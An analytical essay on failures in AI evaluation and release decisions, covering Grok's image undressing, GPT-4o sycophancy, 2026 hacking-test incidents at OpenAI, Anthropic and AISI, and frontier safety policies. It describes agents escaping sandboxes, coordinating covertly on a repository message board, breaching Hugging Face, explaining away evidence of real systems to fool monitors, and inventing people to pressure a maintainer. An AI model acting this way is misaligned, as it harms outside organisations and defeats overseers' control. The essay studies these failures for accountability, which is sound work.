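At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could undress people in photographs. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a very large number of realistic fake images of women and children. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group AI Forensics studied images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of those people, 81% appeared to be women.

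This hazard was much easier to test for than GPT-4o's sycophancy. An evaluator needs only a photograph of a consenting adult and one sentence asking Grok to remove the clothes. Software that does this was already notorious, so no one had to foresee a new kind of misuse. A competent test could therefore have shown the hazard, but it is uncertain whether anyone at xAI or X ordered one, and what happened to the result if they did.

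The public statements don't show whether evaluation or decision-making failed. *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints* (Parkin, 2026) reported in early January that Grok had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing them". This reads like a company's admission, but the chatbot wrote it. A language model can produce a plausible apology without access to any record of what its developer tested, so the statement is not evidence about xAI's process.

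X's statement on 14 January described its remedy. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. It also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, says the editing ban also applies only where such images are illegal, which would leave many people unprotected.

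X introduced these limits within three weeks of the first images in the AI Forensics sample. If the limits worked, the company could probably have had similar ones ready at release. Crowell & Moring report that Musk called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship" and posted a picture of the prime minister in a bikini. His reaction is weaker evidence, because it shows his attitude after the scandal rather than whether he had knowingly accepted the risk before it.

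*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. He may never read his company's safety documents, or he may not have recognised the lawyer's name for them. Either way, his answer does not establish what xAI tested before it released the image editor.

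Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, asked X for an explanation, was dissatisfied with the reply, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission began one too. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) explains that Ofcom will examine whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. That is very nearly the question of whether anyone asked, and the answer should be in a dated file:

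| What X's file contains | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No updated assessment | Failure to ask, and a breach of any legal duty to make one |
| An assessment that never mentions undressing people | Failure to ask, or careless work by the assessors if their instructions covered it |
| An assessment that names the danger and relies on a filter nobody properly tested | Evaluator failure |
| An assessment that names the danger, and an approval that ignores it | Decision failure |
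| An assessment that names the danger, and an approval that gives reasons for running it | Accepted risk |

In the last case, X could have complied with the law and still made an indefensible choice. The file might also leave xAI's role unclear, because Ofcom is investigating X as the operator of a social network, while xAI built the model and would hold most of the test results.

Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions when they were announced but said it still wanted "answers into what went wrong". As of a later update, Ofcom was still requesting information and had not issued a provisional decision. Neither the opening of an investigation, which is not a finding, nor the size of the scandal can settle which row of the table applies.

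### What a company's own account can establish

Without OpenAI's post-mortem, outsiders would have known that GPT-4o had become sycophantic but very little about why. They could not have learned that experts had been uneasy or that OpenAI had considered holding the update back. Lambert expects people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading company decides on releases, and Willison compares it to a good report on a software outage. Its most believable passages are the ones that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as the admission that the launch was "the wrong call".

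But OpenAI had explained the same event differently a few days earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention the experts' doubts or the decision to override them. Everything in that explanation, which Willison criticised as "relatively thin", may be true, but someone who read only that would have taken the episode for a training mistake. OpenAI had weighed the experts' doubts before the launch, so the diagnosis probably changed mainly because the company decided to disclose more.

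The longer account is selective too. OpenAI dates each stage of the rollout and the rollback, but not the experts' remarks or the launch decision. Nor does it say how many experts had doubts, how strongly users in the A/B test preferred the new version, or who approved the launch. "We decided to launch" could refer to a committee's decision after a week of debate or one manager's rushed decision. These failures would need different remedies, but OpenAI has not published the decision record that could tell them apart.

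Companies also choose which failures to explain, so a company's silence about a release is poor evidence that its checks worked. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o after a large public backlash, when silence would have harmed the company. Microsoft first responded to the complaints from India by saying that it had been testing a chat feature there "based on earlier models" since late 2020, and that what it learned had informed the new Bing. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not initially revealed the Indian tests.

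Regulators can demand information that companies leave out. The law requires firms to answer Ofcom accurately and completely, and those that don't can expect fines. Others may not get to see the answers, though. When someone requested X's response under freedom of information law, Ofcom relied on an exemption that allows no public-interest override. Court cases, including the lawsuits over ChatGPT, may reveal more. OpenAI could have answered most of the open questions about GPT-4o much sooner by publishing the experts' notes and the launch approval, with dates included and names removed.

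## Incident reports from test runs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests of hacking skill. The harm came from the testing itself, so the people running the tests were best placed to notice it. Both companies later published accounts that give far more dates than OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, so readers can judge many of the decisions by what staff knew at the time.

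### Two warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its hacking tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep AI agents off the open internet. According to its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach, agents could still fetch software from an internal repository. In May, agents began using this repository to leave notes for one another. One that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the repository to the internet.

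Around that date, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents on the internet without permission. The sandbox was meant to keep agents off the internet and had failed, so the team could see that this mattered without predicting anything. Its members may have thought the failure minor, since the agents seemed to be looking for files they needed and nobody had reported any damage. Those reasons could justify a calm response, but not leaving the sandbox unfixed.

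It is unclear whether the team reported what it saw. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom, if anyone, it told. Lemieux and Abouzeid write in one place that escalation did not lead to an adequate response, and in another that staff did not escalate the signals. If the team did report the hazard, this was a decision failure by whoever received the report; otherwise it was a reporting failure. Either way, a lack of evidence doesn't explain the failure, because OpenAI's own staff had seen the hazard.

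On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using the repository to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

That was a decision failure, because the staff had the right evidence and misread it. Tracing the alert to a hacking test explained where the activity came from but did not show that it was harmless. The agents were supposed to attack the targets in their exercise, and the responders had found them working through infrastructure that OpenAI's other research relied on. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought the alert had an innocent explanation because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

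Investigators later found that the agents had gained administrator access to the repository the evening before. The responders don't appear to have known this on 27 June, so they shouldn't be faulted for not taking it into account. They also shouldn't take all the blame for the advice. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who has the right to pause a run, which suggests that the people on call in June had little guidance. If so, the managers who set up the on-call system share the blame.

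### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the repository unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known vulnerabilities fixed. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

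As a software repair, this was quick and competent. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed on 6 July, so anyone who checked had some reason to think the fix worked.

But OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. This looks like a reporting failure, though the phrase would also fit leaders who had received a report about the board and not understood it, which would be a decision failure. The incident file from 27 June, with a list of the people who opened it, could show which it was.

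Missing information probably affected what the leaders fixed. Closing the software flaw was sensible if they thought that was the problem. Had they known that agents in separate test runs were pooling what they learned, they would have had reason to expect the agents to find another way out.

Even without the board, OpenAI had evidence that agents under test had taken over part of its own infrastructure. Whoever approved the restart two days after that discovery could have insisted on finding out why the agents had done it, or on monitoring their written reasoning from then on. OpenAI had mostly monitored reasoning when staff used models for coding, and did not monitor it in these runs. So the restart also involved a failure to ask for an explanation or for monitoring. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

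### The breach and the week after it

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI describes no alert to its staff on those three days. If there was none, nobody had a warning to ignore at that point, and the fault lies with the earlier decision to restart without better monitoring. Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, its security software detected the attack but rated the alert too low to summon the on-call team.

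Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. This was a sensible question for an employee who had heard nothing about agents on the internet. But between them, OpenAI's staff knew about the sighting in May, the alert in June and the compromise in early July. Someone who knew about all three would probably have asked whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's own models.

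Another security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders again traced it to ExploitGym, but this time they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. OpenAI says it had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face. It found the connection on 20 July, when credentials its agents had collected turned out to match ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken.

Staff stopped the same test on 19 July without knowing whom it had harmed, which makes that decision a useful contrast with 27 June. The July alert was more serious because, by that afternoon, agents had taken control of a machine outside their sandbox, and the compromise two weeks earlier was on record. Still, stopping the run was an ordinary response that the June responders could have chosen too.

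### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has a good case that the scale of the attack was hard to foresee. One of the outside investigators, who had every reason to take such risks seriously, published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It would be unfair to expect an employee on call in June to have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate against another company.

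But nobody had to foresee that to stop the run. If Larkfield's staff find Heron outside its mock network, they don't need to guess which utility it will attack before they switch it off. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were moving through a network they were supposed to be isolated from, so it was clear without hindsight that the isolation wasn't working.

The critics' account also has a weakness, because it leaves out what Wohlstetter called noise. If hacking tests set off dozens of harmless alerts a week, the one on 27 June may have looked routine. OpenAI has not published how many alerts the tests set off. But noise is a better excuse for failing to investigate an alert, and responders investigated this one and correctly identified its cause.

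OpenAI's report is also much more precise about agents than about people. It closes with a table of key technical events, most timed to the minute. The table omits the sighting in late May, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, although the text mentions all three. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only 26 June to 13 July and concentrates on the agents, so it can't supply the missing details about May. The public record shows in great detail what the agents did, but not who approved the restart or what that person had read.

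Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the seven weeks between the first note and the outage as an incubation period in Turner's sense. The label fits the sequence but doesn't help OpenAI decide what to repair. That depends on whether news of the May sighting stopped with the team that made it or reached a manager and went no further.

### A test that OpenAI built afterwards

ExploitGym measures whether a model can break into systems, but not whether it stays within the exercise while doing so. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation that counts how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task.

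In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its usual level when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers, instead of the sparser instructions OpenAI uses for research. The missing test could therefore have revealed the hazard and pointed to a fairly easy way to reduce it.

OpenAI had the new test working within about five weeks of recognising the breach, and built it on a benchmark it was already running. A competent evaluator could probably have built something similar in June. There was reason to try, because ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators suspected that some were impossible. A model under pressure to solve an impossible task might be expected to look for a way around it. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those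 198.

OpenAI's evaluators did not check whether models stayed in bounds. This was an evaluator failure if someone had told them to check, and otherwise a failure to ask. The evidence leans towards a failure to ask, because OpenAI now promises to extend alignment evaluations to models that it uses only internally. The model behind most of the attack was an internal model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

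OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had already studied the incident closely, and it admits that hindsight helped it get better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert might still not have been enough, because one reached responders two weeks before the breach and the run continued.

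OpenAI's new alert rule addresses that problem more directly. Staff are now expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. Had the rule applied on 27 June, the responders could not have let the run continue, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

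### Anthropic's open network

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to start reviewing its own test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock target and find hidden information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.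 The earliest of these incidents was in April.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew the connection was open. Anthropic says either company could have found out by checking the network before the tests, watching the logs during them or reading more of the transcripts afterwards. These were all ordinary precautions in April.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. It also acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic's leaders had ordered a large inspection of the company's defences but failed to ask about evaluations, where it was deliberately running models without their usual safeguards against hacking.

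Anthropic wrote its July account in the spirit of a blameless post-mortem and planned its fixes as though it alone were responsible. That is a reasonable way to get people to speak openly, but the account omits who was supposed to check the connection. The contract with Irregular, or the emails in which the misunderstanding arose, might show whether each company thought the other had checked it.

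### Transcripts that nobody read

The evidence of these attacks was in Anthropic's files for up to three months. This was a testing failure rather than a reporting failure, because no person had seen the evidence and withheld it. Reading transcripts is as much a part of running a test as scoring is, and nobody had read these properly. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after its tests had finished.

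Sampling could easily miss rare events here, as it could in OpenAI's replayed conversations. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 10% sample would have raised that to about 47%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how a company could review transcripts regularly and still find nothing.

Reading every transcript might not have been enough either. Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on the three July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated written claims that the internet was a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's plan to rely on monitoring models' reasoning, although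 OpenAI's agents had written quite openly about their attempts to cheat.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Those runs included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

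Anthropic described this incident in a longer assessment on 9 September. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. This wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like.

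### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model during a test. Anthropic argued that its models had treated real systems as part of an exercise after being told that they had no internet access. On 31 August, it wrote that the incidents reflected a security failure and two alignment problems. In September, it explained why it no longer accepted its July judgment.

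Anthropic's July diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. For the September assessment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence it had encountered, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model could recognise the evidence but explained it away when recognising it would have meant giving up the task.

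The researchers also replayed parts of the run, adding signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the route it had planned. Anthropic describes this willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as recklessness.

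Later replays also cast doubt on a more hopeful part of the July account. Anthropic had taken some comfort from its research model, the newest of the three, because it stopped when it identified its target as real. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck. Anthropic had claimed little, warning in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but readers could easily have remembered the encouraging part.

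The July diagnosis was partly right but incomplete. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. None of the prompts had specified which systems were off limits. When researchers added a notice that the model was not authorised to use the system, the share of replays in which it kept engaging with the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of the harm in that case, but Mythos 5 also needed better training.

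Anthropic's July post already contained some of the evidence against its diagnosis. It quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and reported that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising a real system. Anthropic says it was in a hurry to disclose, and it had begun the review only a week earlier. It now thinks it should not have relied on what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It could have published a short post just as quickly that listed the facts and left the cause open.

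METR has agreed to investigate the incidents, and Lemieux and Abouzeid, who followed the disclosures until the end of September, list its review as still under way. The September diagnosis is therefore Anthropic's own, though a company has little to gain by falsely reporting that its models are less aligned than it had said.

### The combination Anthropic had never tested

Anthropic tests its models for misaligned behaviour before release and had already reported milder forms of both problems in its system cards. It admits that these checks gave no warning of anything so severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and also had no solution within its permitted scope.

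These checks existed to find misaligned behaviour, so this was an evaluator failure. Anthropic rightly points out that nobody can test every set of conditions in which a model might misbehave, but it had overlooked conditions in which its own staff and partners routinely put its models. It had been running hacking exercises since February 2025. Such exercises are normally made to look realistic, and some of them break.

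Anthropic simulated such conditions to see how its models behaved. In one scenario, a model faced a faulty capture-the-flag exercise that it could solve only by going out of bounds. In another, the model could not finish its task without probing the edge of its sandbox or breaking out. The rates below are the shares of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the first scenario or tried to escape in the second.

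| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

At Mythos 5's rate of 82%, two runs of the exercise would have had about a 97% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, but nobody had built the exercise.

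Anthropic emphasises that its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. In the first scenario, the improvement looks smaller when compared with the older models. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took severely harmful actions in only 22% of runs, less often than either newer model. A rate of about 30% therefore doesn't show that a model would behave well outside a simulation. The escape results are more encouraging, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there, while its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

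Anthropic warns against taking the percentages at face value. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The models did severe harm only after concluding, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so it is unclear whether a model that harms a simulated company would also harm a real one.

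The reason the newer models did better is also uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains the newer models' behaviour. Such awareness may also make a model behave worse, if the model treats its surroundings as unreal.

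Anthropic's decision to release a version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to accept failure on impossible tasks probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had also trained a version that practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Staff had weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy. The version without it scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

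Anthropic now calls this a mistake based on imperfect information, which seems fair. On the evidence available, the decision-makers accepted a small decline in alignment in return for a more useful model. The tests had not shown them that the model would do severe harm in 82% of the later exercises. In a later comparison, a checkpoint trained on a broader range of such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for Mythos 5. That supports Anthropic's view, though the broader range included more than the tasks Anthropic had dropped, so the difference overstates the effect of this one choice.

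### When the internet access was deliberate

Nobody at Anthropic chose to connect its models to the internet, so nobody there can have accepted the risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) intentionally gave models internet access in tests that began on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do.

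Over four days, AISI made 122 runs on two hacking challenges. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's statement that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no real-world harm.

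The AISI case looks more like an accepted risk than any of the incidents at OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet and that their safeguards were off. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated, so AISI doesn't seem to have accepted the risk of agents deceiving strangers.

The instructions are further evidence that AISI had not thought through the danger to outsiders. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. An organisation that had seriously weighed the danger would probably have started by forbidding attacks on outsiders. Errors in some prompts also left agents with no solution within the exercise. But Lemieux and Abouzeid quote AISI's view that these errors do not fully explain what happened, because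 some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

AISI also had a recent warning. Four days before the runs began, OpenAI announced that models in a hacking test had attacked another company. AISI did not yet know about Anthropic's incidents, which became public on 30 July, but OpenAI's news was reason enough to recheck any test that gave hacking agents a working internet connection. If nobody at AISI did, the institute failed to ask about a risk it had been warned of.

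The institute's monitoring worked better than either company's. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, then ended the tests and declared an incident. OpenAI took a week after the breach to recognise its own agents, and Anthropic took months.

A planning document from before 25 July could show whether AISI accepted the risk or missed it. If the planners wrote about the chance that agents would attack or deceive members of the public, and someone approved the runs anyway, AISI accepted the risk, and critics can argue about whether a public body should have taken it on behalf of people who had no say. If they wrote about internet access only as a way to make the test realistic, AISI missed the risk, even though it opened the connection on purpose.

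## What the records kept under frontier safety policies show

A planning document written before AISI's tests would be good evidence because its writers could not have known the results. Frontier safety policies have the same advantage. If a company publishes a rule and then breaks it, investigators don't have to guess how a sensible person would have interpreted the evidence, which is the step most affected by hindsight bias.

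Suppose Larkfield's rule against releasing a model that reaches a control system also names the test and who decides. Larkfield has then set the question, the threshold and the decision-maker before anyone knows the result, so selling Heron after it reaches the pumps is plainly a decision failure. OpenAI had no such rule about personality faults when it launched its flattering GPT-4o update, so people can still argue about whether the experts' unease should have stopped the launch.

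A rule is this useful only if someone could break it. "We will release Heron only if the risk is acceptable" is almost impossible to break, because the chief executive decides what is acceptable.

### Three policies compared

The comparison below uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

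| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
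| What a result triggers | Protections that Anthropic plans to keep or build, and a written argument about the remaining risk | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical | Closer assessment at an "alert threshold", and a safety case before external release at a critical level |
| Who can let a model through | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' models | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
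| What the company publishes | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions disclosed | System cards at release | No fixed public report, though it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, although the company tests its models' hacking skill extensively. If one of those models caused a disaster by hacking, investigators would have fewer written commitments to judge Anthropic against than they would have for OpenAI. The policy's list of threats is a minimum, however, and Anthropic must publish its criteria for choosing which threats to assess, so an omission would at least be on record.

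OpenAI sets the most definite threshold for cyber attacks. It counts a model as Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Evaluators can still disagree about how many systems count as "many", but they know what to test.

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level to give early warning. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold was badly placed. But an outsider who learned only that a model was below the current threshold would not know whether it had crossed an earlier one.

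Google DeepMind's framework also requires safeguards against misuse, such as cyber attacks, only for external release. If the company's agents broke into another company during an internal hacking test, as OpenAI's did, the lack of those safeguards would not breach this part of the framework. The framework's rules on misalignment also cover high-risk internal uses.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't identify who sits on the "governance function", so an investigator could not tell from it who decided to release a model. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in its review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the version's tighter security but calls its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

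All three companies also make allowances for their rivals. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Google DeepMind may reason that a release adds little danger if similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of OpenAI's statement in its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. To judge a release under these clauses, investigators need to know what the company believed about its competitors at the time, which is easy to misremember later.

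Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies resist written triggers because these expose trade-offs and reduce managers' freedom under competitive pressure. Companies also have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a badly set trigger either raises false alarms, which create pressure to relax it, or lets harm build up unnoticed.

### The lapses Anthropic reported

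In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. Its evaluators finished their latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. They replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they thought were better, although on one reading they should have updated the policy first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide a safety buffer that the policy required. The buffer was meant to give warning before a model came within a factor of six of the dangerous level in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

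Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is the easiest to prove but probably the least important, because staff used the time to improve their elicitation. Without the missing techniques, the tests could have failed to reveal a dangerous ability, but proving that requires an argument about the quality of the tests. An investigator who only counted breaches would give both lapses the same weight.

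The new version of the policy, published the same day, relaxed several of the rules involved in these lapses. It extended the testing interval to six months, dropped the sixfold buffer and replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and that the science was not yet advanced enough to set a precise buffer.

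These are good reasons, because rushed tests are often worse and a number that nobody can calculate is useless as a safeguard. But the same conduct a year later would have produced fewer recorded lapses, so a cleaner record would not have shown that Anthropic's testing had improved.

Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were sound. Such a review would catch a missed deadline, but it could easily approve a test that was run on time and was too weak to find anything.

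### When nobody could rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security for the model. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in August 2026. However, it paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

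Like OpenAI's 30-minute alert rule, this standard favours stopping when the evidence is unclear, which makes a weak test less dangerous. If Larkfield's evaluators admit that two hours is too short to tell whether Heron can reach the pumps, the company has to treat it as if it can.

But a company must still judge whether a danger can be ruled out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It then published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so the determination made less practical difference than it might have.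 A company has more reason to find that it can still rule a danger out when crossing the threshold would trigger more burdensome requirements.

### Disputes over compliance

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that a High rating required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It said that proxy tests had not shown such autonomy and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

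If the critics read the rule correctly, the release was a decision failure whether or not the model ever did any harm. If OpenAI read it correctly, the release complied, but only as far as the proxy tests could measure autonomy. The best evidence would be a note the advisory group wrote before the release explaining how it interpreted the rule. An interpretation that first appeared after the complaint would deserve much less weight.

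Anthropic had faced a smaller ambiguity over its autonomy tasks in 2024 and had listed it among its lapses. OpenAI had more at stake, because California by then required large developers to follow their published policies. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach five months later suggests that it needed better protection against misaligned models inside the company, whether or not the rule required it. The breach doesn't settle the dispute, because a different, internal model carried out most of that attack.

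*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post written when version 2 came out, identified part of the problem. It called the new structure more sensible than the old one but argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. On that view, even a perfectly clear trigger would have left room to dispute whether the company had done enough.

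The main complaint about Google was about how it published safety information. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it had honoured its commitments. It had described the first release as experimental, and said the model had been through safety checks.

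A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, because Google may have finished them before the release and taken three weeks to write them up. If so, investigators can't use the delay to work out whether evaluators or executives missed a hazard. But until a report appears, outsiders can't check whether the company saw the results before the release. Dated test logs would be much better evidence of this than the report's publication date.

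Under its current framework, Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The label "experimental" doesn't settle whether the model needed a full assessment, because members of the public could use it. Applying the exception to a public release would cover far more people than the example suggests.

### When the rule changes first

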